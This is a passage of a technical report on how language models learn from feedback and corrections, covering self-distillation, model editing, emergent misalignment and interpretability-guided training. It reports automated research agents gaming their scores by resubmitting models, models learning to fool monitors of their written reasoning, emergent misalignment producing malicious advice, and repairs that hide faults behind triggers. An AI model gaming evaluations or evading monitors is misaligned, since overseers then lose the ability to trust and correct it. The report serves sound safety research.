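The error messages alone don't explain SDPO's lead. The trained model solved 39.9% of the problems when the teacher copy received only error messages, 42.6% when it received only one of the model's successful attempts, and 48.3% when it received both. These runs were shorter than the main one, so they aren't exactly comparable to GRPO's 41.2%, but they don't suggest that error messages alone work better than a reward.

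*Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) suggests that raw failure messages often report a failure without explaining which decision caused it. For example, "Division by zero in line 73" locates the crash, but the mistake may be in line 20.

Song and colleagues' critic was about 30 times the size of the learner, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so part of the gain may come from knowledge passing from the larger model to the smaller one. But the content of the criticism clearly mattered, because their revision method did much worse when they replaced the criticism with a sentence indicating only whether the previous answer was correct.

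They also found that putting the criticism in the prompt and rewarding the revised answer usually isn't enough. Models trained this way became better at revising but hardly improved on their first attempts. One exception was a type of puzzle about binary matrices, where this simple approach reached 95% on first attempts, almost as high as the new methods, while ordinary GRPO reached 12.5%.

Kara and Ersoy had their learner generate the same number of answers with each method, but this comparison leaves out the computation used to run the critic. They tested on only 30 problems, with 12 attempts at each. The reward-trained model got 71 of the 360 attempts right and the critique-trained one got 129. Kara and Ersoy also reported each method's best result during training, measured on those same 30 problems, so the figures are probably too high.

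Rewards did better in some of Hübotter and colleagues' other experiments. They tested SDPO and GRPO with two models on five tasks in science and tool use, giving each method five hours on the same hardware. There was no text feedback, so SDPO used successful attempts instead. It did better than GRPO in seven of the ten comparisons but worse on biology with both models and on tool use with one. SDPO also did worse on programming with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, probably because a weak model can't work out from the feedback what it did wrong.

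### What a useful critique contains

A critique can be a better correction than a complete reference solution, even though it contains less information. In Kara and Ersoy's experiment, the trained model got 129 of 360 attempts right when its teacher copy saw a critique of the learner's own solution, compared with 110 when the teacher copy saw the reference solution.

They explain the difference by looking at the weights of individual tokens. A reference solution is worded differently and may take another approach, so it lowers the probability of nearly every token in the learner's answer, including the correct steps. Their critic instead copied the correct steps word for word and rewrote only the faulty ones, so the teacher copy made the correct steps more likely and sharply lowered the probabilities at the error. Writing only "this step is correct" didn't work, because without the learner's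 wording in the prompt, the teacher shifted towards other phrasings.

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested more directly whether self-distillation locates errors. They collected wrong solutions to logic puzzles and maths problems from three models and used other models to find the first error in each. They then compared how much the teacher copy's probabilities changed just after the error with how much they usually changed after correct sentences.

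On the logic puzzles, a reference solution barely helped the smallest learner, which had 1.7 billion parameters. The change after the error was 0.17 standard deviations smaller than usual, and the wrong tokens became slightly more likely. With a critique by GPT-5.2, which had only the same reference solution to work from, the change was 0.75 standard deviations larger than usual, and the wrong tokens became clearly less likely.

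Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that finding an error requires a search, which a model carries out when it writes a critique but not when it only calculates the probabilities of existing tokens. When they separated the two parts of the critique, they found that quoting the faulty sentence contributed most to locating the error, while giving the reason contributed most to pushing the model away from it.

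The 1.7-billion-parameter learner's critiques of its own solutions were much weaker than GPT-5.2's. The learner pointed to a place within five sentences of a real error in about 20% of its wrong solutions, while GPT-5.2 did so in about 60%. GPT-5.2 was also one of the two models that judged which errors were real, which may have favoured its own critiques.

### When training on feedback fails

Training the student towards the teacher copy can make the student worse, even when the teacher copy gives better answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves this for the usual ways of measuring the gap between the two.

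Suppose a model gives one right answer 49% of the time, a different right answer 1% of the time and a wrong answer 50% of the time. After it reads the feedback, these become 20%, 40% and 40%, so its accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. The model with the feedback is the teacher, and the model without it is the student. But the student trains on its own answers, which almost never include the second right answer, so most of the training is on the other two. The teacher lowers the probability of the first right answer much more than that of the wrong one, so the first updates make the wrong answer more common.

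*Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026) studies models that search for information as they answer. Feedback in the prompt often improved their performance, but training didn't reliably preserve the improvement. The models began to repeat templates that had little to do with the question. In such a case, it may be better to leave the feedback in the prompt.

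The teacher copy can also be misled by the student's mistakes, because it judges each token after reading everything the student has written so far. *Knowing When to Teach* (2026) finds that the teacher increasingly continues the student's mistaken reasoning as errors accumulate. In that paper, training only from points where the teacher can still recover improved results on maths problems in ten languages.

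Researchers disagree about whether the teacher should improve along with the student. In Hübotter and colleagues' programming test, a teacher that could improve but stayed close to its initial state reached 50.6%, compared with 48.8% for one that never changed. When the teacher changed as fast as the student, the best result was 36.1% and training eventually broke down. But *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that even slow changes to the teacher did harm with another model. Training made the student more confident, which made the next teacher even more confident.

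### Remarks from real users

Critics in these experiments are instructed to find errors, often with a reference solution to help them, whereas chatbot users just want a better answer. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025) studied WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. It counted 26.5% of all user messages as new attempts at a request that also contained feedback, such as asking for more detail. After the fifth turn, the share was 83%.

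Jin and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B revise answers in response to these messages and trained it with DPO to prefer the revisions. The table shows each version's win rate on new turns from WildChat conversations and on AlpacaEval 2.0, and its score on Arena-Hard. Other language models judged the answers.

| Training | WildChat conversations | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
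| Answers rewritten without the user's remark | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Answers revised after the user's remark | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Scores from a general reward model | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |

The second and third rows show that the remarks helped on the kind of conversation they came from but made little difference on the two standard tests, where the reward model did much better. The two methods didn't use equal resources, since training on rewards involved choosing among many candidate answers.

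Even the gains from revised answers depended heavily on a reward model, which Jin and colleagues used to discard low-quality data, including revisions that scored below the original answer. Without this filtering, the gain over the untrained model on the WildChat conversations fell from 23.4 points to 2.5.

Some of the noise may come from how they prepared the data. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, they replaced its answers with new ones from Llama but kept the users' messages. A user could therefore appear to complain about something the new answer got right.

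In a separate experiment on reasoning, Jin and colleagues simulated the users. They took a set of maths solutions in which people had marked the wrong steps, and turned these marks into comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Training on the revised solutions raised the average score on four tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. This is encouraging because the comments gave no reasons or right answers, but the experiment did not compare this method with training on rewards.

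Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that real remarks could also do harm. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers for conversations in which users had been dissatisfied, with or without the user's remark, and trained two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set. With remarks from WildChat, both models scored higher on MT-Bench, a test with short questions, than without them (6.86 against 6.38 for Vicuna, and 6.32 against 5.77 for Mistral). With remarks from another collection, LMSYS, only Vicuna improved.

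On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed questions, the remarks lowered the scores in all four cases. Mistral's score fell from 51.7 to 31.8 with the WildChat data, and Vicuna scored lower than it had before any training. Liu and colleagues suggest that the remarks teach a model to guess at unstated wishes, which is a disadvantage when the instructions are already clear.

One example, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", may be a new request rather than a correction. A model that learns from many such remarks could start adding things that most people didn't ask for. Praise is unreliable too, because some users praised a model for complying with a harmful request it should have refused.

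It is also hard to detect feedback automatically. In conversations that Liu and colleagues had labelled by hand, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback, and about 61% of the messages it flagged actually were feedback.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) applies self-distillation to conversations with users, treating the user's next message as feedback. This implicitly trains the model to give users what they want, under idealised assumptions about how they respond. Those assumptions would also have to hold for a user who praises a harmful answer.

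### Automated repair of named failures

A correction can also concern a general pattern, such as a model's habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. Someone then has to design the training that removes it. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, presented an AI agent that did this for sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training). Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended the idea to ten failures:

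- sycophancy
- compliance with jailbreaks
- obeying instructions hidden in data (prompt injection)
- power seeking
- deception
- claims that a source doesn't support (hallucination)
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. It then saw the model's scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again. The agents never saw the test questions, and methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities were disqualified.

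A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, and its overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. Closing 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another gives 40%, while closing none of it on one benchmark gives zero, regardless of the others. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents hadn't worked with.

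Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety for ideas. Each had up to eight hours, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. For three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's abilities. Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception and the researchers closed 20%.

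Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 methods, so it was probably partly luck. A fairer test would give the researchers as many attempts as the agents had, with the same feedback after each one.

This use of feedback differs from the others in this section because nobody corrected individual answers. People named the failures and chose the benchmarks, and the agents worked from scores. The agents were therefore open to reward hacking themselves. Chen and colleagues caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the reported methods came from these attempts.

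The repairs often resembled self-distillation. About three quarters of the methods trained a model on its own outputs, and nearly all the methods for sycophancy used the model's own non-sycophantic answers. The agents weren't allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour, so the target models must already have been able to produce many of the better answers.

Chen and colleagues tried a similar approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher. After about 60 hours and about 2,400 training examples, the model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The audit covered only those ten failures, and Sonnet 5 had used it to choose the training data, so the result doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace the full training.

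The work first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title is more accurate, because the agents need a benchmark to work against, which limits the method to failures that people already know how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research produces results that are hard to check. If agents did that research, it could contain systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, and developers would then trust a model that still has faults.

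## What a correction changes beyond the case corrected

When a teacher corrects an answer, she usually wants the model to stop making a whole class of errors, but one example can't show which class she has in mind.

Suppose a garden centre's chatbot answers "yes" whenever a customer asks if a tree can stay outside all year. A customer in Aberdeen asks about a lemon tree, and the teacher corrects the answer to "no", because frost would kill it. The model could learn any of these rules:

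| Question | Right answer | "No" if frost would kill the tree (intended) | "No" to this exact question | "No" to any tree in Aberdeen | "No" to any lemon tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon tree in Aberdeen (corrected) | no | no | no | no | no |
| Orange tree in Aberdeen | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Apple tree in Aberdeen | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Lemon tree in Seville | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

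All four rules fit the correction, but only the intended one gives the right answers for both the orange tree and the apple tree, so those two questions would distinguish it from the other three. A fifth rule, answering "no" about any citrus tree, would also get both right, and the teacher would need the question about Seville to rule it out. A large network can form far more rules than these, so a short list of questions can't show which one it has learned.

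Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, state the problem mathematically. A language model gives each token a probability that depends on the tokens before it. Training on a text determines these probabilities only for sequences that occur in the text. Infinitely many models therefore fit the correction about the lemon tree perfectly but assign different probabilities to statements about the orange tree. The model that training produces depends on what the original model had learned, which weights the developer changes, and technical settings such as the size of each training step.

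### When the lesson is too narrow

Researchers have studied this closely in *model editing*, which changes some of a language model's weights to replace a single fact. Suppose they want the model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English" instead of "French". (The new facts in such tests are often false, so that the model can't have known them already.) Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, describe how the most common methods work:

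1. The software picks a layer of the network and a token with a strong influence on the answer, usually the last token of the subject's name.
2. It records the internal state *k* that enters the layer at that token. The layer multiplies *k* by its weights W.
3. It searches for an output *m* that would make the model answer "English".
4. It changes the weights by the amount Δ that brings (W + Δ)*k* as close as possible to *m*.

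*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) lists three standard checks for an edited model. The model should give the new answer to the original question (reliability) and to rewordings of it (generalizability), and keep its previous answers to unrelated questions (locality).

An edit can pass all three checks and still leave the model's knowledge inconsistent. If Lionel Messi joins Inter Miami, the league he plays in and the country he lives in change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, called such consequences *ripple effects* and tested three editing methods for them. They counted only edits that had worked on the original question, and only test questions where the model already knew the relevant facts before the edit. Average accuracy was still only 38% to 66%.

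Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures for each of three models edited with a method called ROME. The models kept their old answer in 20% to 27% of these failures. In the rest, they gave a wrong or unrelated answer, or something like "unknown". Starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact, without changing the weights, worked better than ROME, by an average of 29 percentage points on a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters.

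Later tests cast doubt even on the basic success rates. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compares the usual evaluation with one closer to real use. On one set of questions, the MEND method's success rate fell from 96.7% to 28.8%, and the ROME method's from 96.4% to 74.1%. In the usual tests, the model is often given the correct earlier tokens of the answer when it predicts the next one, which probably explains part of the gap.

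Liu and colleagues edited a Llama model with MEMIT, a successor to ROME, then tested it on sentences with "not" added. On one dataset, the model gave the new answer 98.2% of the time, and still gave it 69.4% of the time when the sentence ended in "is not". Some of this weakness may predate the edit, since language models often handle negation badly in unfinished sentences. The results also varied more than the paper's description of total collapse suggests. On another dataset, the model gave the new answer after "is not" only 6.2% of the time.

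They also asked edited models whether the new statements were true or false. A Qwen model edited with MEMIT completed 93.4% of the sentences in one dataset with the new answer, but only 37.3% of its true-or-false answers were correct. Every statement in this test was true according to the edits, so a model that always answered "true" would have scored 100%.

Edits carry over better in recent chat models. Ye and colleagues edited several models and then asked them ordinary chat questions that required the new fact as one step. After Qwen3.5-9B was edited with ROME, its answers scored 65.8 out of 100 for agreement with the new fact, up from 6.4 before editing. When the edited model answered correctly, it reasoned step by step 81.3% of the time. Most answers scored at one extreme or the other, with 56.7% receiving the highest score and 24.2% the lowest.

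Correcting a fact can also correct a model's answers about what follows from it, if the model works out those consequences while answering. I expect this reasoning to help less with a habit such as flattery, because a model doesn't look up a habit as a step in its reasoning.

### Damage to other answers

An edit can be too narrow in one respect and too broad in another. Ye and colleagues asked models edited with MEMIT about other properties of the same subject, such as Darrieux's profession. The models favoured the new answer over the right one in 70% to 75% of cases, compared with 2% to 6% before editing. They had learned something like "whenever this name appears, answer English". When asked about the same property of a different subject, they favoured the new answer in only about 20% of cases.

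Ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact did more harm. With Mistral-7B, both of these error rates rose above 98%, and the fluency score of its chat answers fell from 98.6 to 21.4.

When Ye and colleagues reduced MEMIT's learning rate from 0.5 to 0.01, the new answer spread less than with a later method that had constraints to prevent such spread. The higher rate had fitted the edited facts just as well, so a developer checking only the usual success rate would not have noticed the extra spread.

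Training can also weaken abilities unrelated to the correction, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Overall accuracy can hide this, since an update that fixes 40 errors on a 1,000-question test and causes 40 new ones leaves accuracy unchanged. Simard and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that this doesn't matter if a team needs only a summary score. But when a product has to behave predictably, any loss means testing the whole model again.

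Two correct lessons can combine to produce a new error. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (Khani and Ribeiro, 2023) demonstrates this with a model that multiplies three inputs by weights and adds the results. If several sets of weights fit the examples, training picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

1. A teacher gives the example that the inputs (1, 1, 0) should produce 2. Trained on this alone, the model has the weights (1, 1, 0).
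2. The original training data also contain the inputs (0, 1, 1), which should produce 2 as well. Trained on both examples, the model has the weights (2/3, 4/3, 2/3).
3. For the inputs (0, 0, 1), the first model predicts 0, but the combined model predicts 2/3.
4. If the teacher confirms that 0 is right and adds this example, the weights become (0, 2, 0), which fit all three examples.

The disagreement in step 3 reveals the problem. CoDev, a tool by Khani and Ribeiro, looks for such disagreements in text classifiers. It trains a simple "local" model on each concept and a "global" model on everything, and has GPT-3 write new examples on which the two are likely to disagree. The teacher labels these examples, and each label corrects whichever model was wrong. When someone adds a concept, CoDev repeats the check for the earlier ones.

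Khani and Ribeiro tested CoDev on a classifier that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Ribeiro and Scott Lundberg had already used an earlier tool, AdaTest, to repair six concepts, stopping when they found it hard to produce more failures. CoDev quickly found about five more types of error in each concept.

They then checked whether teaching a second concept affected the first. For each pair of concepts and each tool, they labelled 50 sentences on which the models before and after the second lesson disagreed:

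| First concept, then second concept | Broken with AdaTest | Repaired with AdaTest | Broken with CoDev | Repaired with CoDev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word means the same as "not" plus its opposite, then modifiers change what a question asks | 24 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Synonyms mean the same, then "less" plus a word means "more" plus its opposite | 18 | 18 | 9 | 20 |

These numbers show that a new lesson can improve an old one as well as damage it. They don't measure how common such interference is overall, because the sample contains only sentences on which the models disagreed.

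A one-sided set of examples can also teach a shortcut. In another experiment, Khani and Ribeiro started from product reviews in which every mention of "battery life" was positive and every mention of "my skin" was negative. Training on more such reviews raised accuracy on them from 86.7% to 98.6%, but lowered accuracy on the full set of reviews with those phrases, positive or negative, from 82.6% to 80.7%. With CoDev, accuracy on the full set reached 94.5%. A highly accurate classifier supplied the labels, so a human teacher might have done worse.

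### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. The training data paired 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). Some of the trained model's answers advised users to electrocute themselves or argued for the eradication of humans (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*).

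*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that secure code did not have this effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that presenting the insecure code as material for a security course also largely removed the effect. The code was nearly the same, so its apparent purpose must have mattered. An answer that slips a security flaw into someone's program fits both the rule "write insecure code" and the rule "harm the user". If the user has asked for flawed code to study, the answer fits only the first rule.

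Wang and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. They tested the models on 44 prompts and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong advice in any one field caused broad misalignment, but training on correct advice did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared when they rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, although a reward contains much less information than a written answer.

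A few wrong labels didn't produce visible misalignment in these tests. With health advice, it became visible when 25% of the answers were subtly wrong, and with code when 75% were insecure. An honest teacher would rarely make that many mistakes, but someone trying to sabotage a model could include them on purpose.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, software that breaks down a network's internal activity into many directions. One direction was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during its first training on large amounts of text, and that later training on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, along with the rest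 of their behaviour.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides further evidence for this explanation. It identifies a small set of such directions in a model before the harmful training. Blocking them in the model's activity throughout that training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

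The origin of these characters is less clear. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar directions to web texts about villains and domination. Training on those human-written texts didn't reliably cause misalignment, but training on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. Perhaps misalignment requires training the model to give bad answers in its own role as assistant, not just training it on texts about someone who would.

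Other studies suggest that the effect is less uniform. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that it varied between test questions and could be partly predicted from the model's internal activity before the narrow training. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it was very sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. Domingues and colleagues add that reported rates depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds. They consider the cause unsettled because researchers have supported each explanation with different models and data.

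The basic finding seems secure, since several groups have found it in different models. It is much less certain that ordinary, well-meant corrections often have such wide effects.

### Repair and concealment

Corrections can remove the errors a teacher sees without removing their cause. This can happen even if the model isn't trying to deceive her, because a rule that works only on the kind of question she asks also fits her corrections.

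Wang and colleagues tried to reverse the misalignment that insecure code had caused in GPT-4o. They trained the misaligned model for 35 steps, on fewer than 150 examples of either secure code or correct health advice. Secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%, and health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But after longer training, the model given health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one given secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that the health advice had mainly suppressed the spread of the bad behaviour without undoing what the model had learned from the insecure code.

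Such quick recoveries can also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to remove misalignment almost at once. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

A developer can check whether the cause of an error remains after a correction by recreating the circumstances in which the error arose. Domingues and colleagues cite a study in which some treatments for emergent misalignment produced models that passed standard tests but misbehaved when the prompt contained certain triggers. For edited facts, *ThinkEval* (2025) tests whether the old fact can still be deduced from the model's answers to related questions. If a model no longer names Paris as the capital of France but still says that the French parliament is in Paris and that the parliament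 is in the capital, the old fact can still be deduced.

Developers could also train the corrected model and a model that never had the error on the same few examples of it. If the corrected model picks up the error much faster, the correction probably left some of the cause in place.

Internal measurements can help detect misalignment when behaviour looks normal. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the toxic direction became more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although the misalignment score was still 0%. A model trained to cheat on programming tasks also scored 0%, but the same direction was more active, and other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive. But Wang and colleagues found this direction by studying models they already knew to be misaligned, so low activity there wouldn't rule out a different fault.

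### Checking a repair

The teacher should set aside variants of the error before she corrects the model. For the lemon tree, these would include rewordings, other trees that frost would kill, and cases where the original "yes" was right. Without the last group, a chatbot that answered "no" to everything would pass. Liu and colleagues attribute the inflated success rates in model editing to a similar lack of negative cases.

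Passing a small number of variants doesn't prove much. A model that still fails on 10% of variants would pass a test of 30 about 4% of the time. If the teacher adds a failed variant to the training data, she has to replace it in the test, because the model may have memorised it.

She also needs regression tests, a software engineering term for tests that check whether a change has broken something that used to work. These should include her earlier corrections and a broad sample of questions the model already answered correctly. She should count new errors and repaired ones separately, and read the new errors, since a total can hide an important failure.

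The hardest part is testing behaviour that nobody has tried to correct. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark for this, EMERGE, with 3,202 test items on eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They test a model before and after narrow training, leaving out items on the subject of that training. They also measure its general ability, coherence and refusals, because a model that has become confused or less willing to answer can look misaligned when it isn't, or the reverse.

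For nearly all their datasets, they also train a control model on the same prompts with good answers. A teacher can do the same on a smaller scale by training one copy of the chatbot on her corrections and another on good answers to the same questions. If both copies become worse at arithmetic, the cause is probably the training procedure rather than the content of her corrections.

Domingues and colleagues applied the benchmark to eight models and thirteen datasets. Some models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate behaved badly in quite different ways, which a single score would not show. The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

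### Separate modules and one large network

Simard and colleagues addressed these problems by building a model from separately taught parts and keeping every part under version control. If the gardening classifier starts rejecting pages about roses, its teacher can inspect the botanical-garden classifier on its own and, if the fault is there, return to an earlier version. Repairing one part can still cause errors in the classifiers that use it, but the teacher knows which classifiers those are. In a single large network, many behaviours depend on the same weights, and there is no list of which behaviours a change might affect.

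Developers can use version control for large networks too, by saving each version of the weights with the corrections that produced it and restoring an earlier version if an update causes trouble. But the weights don't store each correction separately. Removing the third of ten corrections generally means training again without it, and the new model may differ in other ways.

A developer can keep corrections separate by storing them in the prompt, although two instructions there may still conflict. She can also use an adapter, a small set of added weights that she can attach or remove.

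An adapter makes a correction easy to undo but doesn't limit what the correction affects. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which the simplest kind of adapter, attached to a single weight matrix, was enough to cause emergent misalignment.

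## Shaping what concepts a model learns

The correction about the lemon tree in Aberdeen was consistent with several rules, and more labelled answers could only eliminate some of them afterwards. A teacher who wants to influence which rule the model learns has to correct more than its answers. She can correct its reason for an answer, a concept it uses to reach that answer, or the change that training makes inside the network.

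### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Suppose most of the gardening pages in a training set come from one publisher, whose name appears at the bottom of every page. A classifier could learn to identify gardening pages by that name. It would label these pages correctly, so a teacher who corrects its outputs would find no errors in them.

In *explanatory interactive learning*, the software shows the teacher the model's answer and which parts of the page it depended on, so she can accept the answer but reject the reason. Suppose the model correctly answers "yes" but relies on the name at the foot of the page. One way to correct this is to train the model on copies of the page with other names there, all labelled "yes". Another is to have the teacher mark the name, and penalise the model during training if the marked words affect its output.

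Suppose the word "pruning" and a publisher's name always occur together in the training pages, and a page with both should score 1. A linear classifier trained with a penalty on large weights gives each a weight of 0.5, so a pruning guide from another publisher scores only 0.5. If the penalty counts the weight of the publisher's name 99 times as heavily, the weights become 0.99 for "pruning" and 0.01 for the name, and the other publisher's guide scores 0.99.

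The teacher can reject only the reasons she sees, and highlighted words show only roughly what a network does. If the software highlights "pot", she can't tell whether the model has recognised a plant pot or just the word.

A language model can state its reasons in sentences, which are much easier to correct. But the stated reasoning may not be what produced the answer, and training on that reasoning can make it less reliable. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a review of research on this problem, cites work by Baker and others in which models learned to fool a monitor that read their written reasoning.

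### Concept bottlenecks

In a *concept bottleneck model*, the first part of the network estimates a set of named concepts, and the second part works out the answer from those estimates alone.

For the garden centre, the concepts could be whether a tree survives frost and whether a place gets frost. Suppose the first part gives the lemon tree a 0.8 chance of surviving frost and Aberdeen a 0.95 chance of getting it. The second part calculates a 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 chance that frost will kill the tree, and answers "yes, it can stay outside". The teacher sees that 0.8 is wrong and changes it to 0. The chance that frost will kill the tree becomes 0.95, and the answer changes to "no".

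If she also trains the first part on the corrected value, the fix should also work for lemon trees in other towns. It need not make the answer for Seville wrong, because the model estimates Seville's frost separately. Whether it helps with orange trees depends on how the first part generalises, so some of the earlier ambiguity remains.

This is decomposition by the teacher within a single network, and it has similar drawbacks. Someone has to choose the concepts and label examples of each, although a language model can now supply many of those labels. If the list leaves out greenhouses, the model can't take them into account. The estimates can also carry hidden information. When a developer trains both parts together, the first may learn to output 0.80 for some trees and 0.83 for others, encoding something unrelated to frost. A teacher who overwrites the number would erase that information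 too.

Most large language models have no such layer of named concepts. Researchers have to look for concepts after training, for example with the kind of sparse autoencoder that revealed the toxic direction in GPT-4o. In this report, a *feature* is a direction found by such an autoencoder. Another program labels each feature based on the texts that activate it.

### Dividing an update into labelled parts

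Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026) proposes using such labels during training. Goodfire is a company that develops interpretability tools, which are used to find out what a network's internal activity represents. Its chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, calls the proposal *intentional design*. The aim is to see what a model would learn from each training example and then choose which of those things it should learn.

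In one example, a model is trained on many texts in which it does basic maths while speaking like a pirate. This improves its maths but also teaches it to speak like a pirate all the time. Ordinary training offers no way to teach the model the maths in these texts without the pirate speech.

To separate them, the software first computes the gradient, which indicates how a small change in the network's internal activity would affect the training loss. It then gives each feature *i* the score

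attribution*ᵢ* = (1/*T*) Σₜ *aᵢ*(*t*) ⟨*dᵢ*, *g*(*t*)⟩

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the text, *aᵢ*(*t*) is how active the feature is at token *t*, *dᵢ* is the feature's direction, and *g*(*t*) is the gradient at that token. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which measures how closely the two directions align.

Suppose the text has four tokens and the pirate feature is active only on "matey", with a strength of 2. If the inner product there is −0.3, the attribution is 2 × (−0.3) / 4 = −0.15. The minus sign means that a stronger pirate feature would lower the loss, so training will tend to strengthen it.

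In the essay's example, training would strengthen features for maths and pirate speech. It would also strengthen features for encouraging language and for transitional phrases that begin with "So", neither of which anyone would have thought to test for.

A teacher could now say "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate". Software would match the remark to the labels, and a selection algorithm would leave out the matching parts of the update. Goodfire suggests that the algorithm might instead reverse those parts, so that examples of pirate speech make the model less likely to use it. A language model with a written set of principles could take the teacher's place and judge what the model being trained should learn from each example.

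The formula has two limits for this plan. It multiplies by the feature's activity, so a feature that is inactive on the text scores zero, even if training is about to make the model use it. It also measures the effect of changing the network's activity, whereas training changes the weights. McGrath calls this way of understanding gradients "somewhat hacky". He also concedes that a developer could solve the pirate problem in other ways, such as training on pairs of solutions with and without pirate speech. He claims his method has the advantage of needing no extra data and working on each example inside the training loop.

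The essay states that suitable selection algorithms exist but doesn't describe one. It also states that Goodfire's techniques can so far shape only relatively simple behaviours.

Intentional design and machine teaching both try to turn an expert's specific remark into a specific change in the model. In Simard's machine teaching, the teacher starts from an error in the model's behaviour and supplies a feature, such as a botanical-garden classifier. She knows what the feature means because she taught it. In Goodfire's intentional design, the features already exist inside the network, and software gives them tentative labels. The expert doesn't have to build the concept, but she can't select it if the network has no separate direction for it or the label is wrong.

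Goodfire also wants to control how much the model relies on each feature, which Simard left to the algorithm. A working selection algorithm would let the teacher decide that as well.

### Why blocking a direction fails

Goodfire reports that removing the pirate direction from every update eventually fails to stop the model from learning pirate speech, because the model develops another way to express the concept.

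A model with two adjustable numbers shows why. Let *u* be the strength of the labelled pirate direction and *v* the strength of some other direction that also produces a little pirate speech. The model's total tendency to speak like a pirate is *u* + 0.1*v*, and the training texts call for a total of 1. Both numbers start at 0, and training reduces the loss

½(1 − *u* − 0.1*v*)²

With a step size of 0.5, the tendency comes within 1% of its target after seven steps, almost entirely through changes to *u*. If the developer blocks every change to *u*, training raises *v* instead. This takes 919 steps, but the model still ends up speaking like a pirate, and the developer's tool reads zero because it measures *u*.

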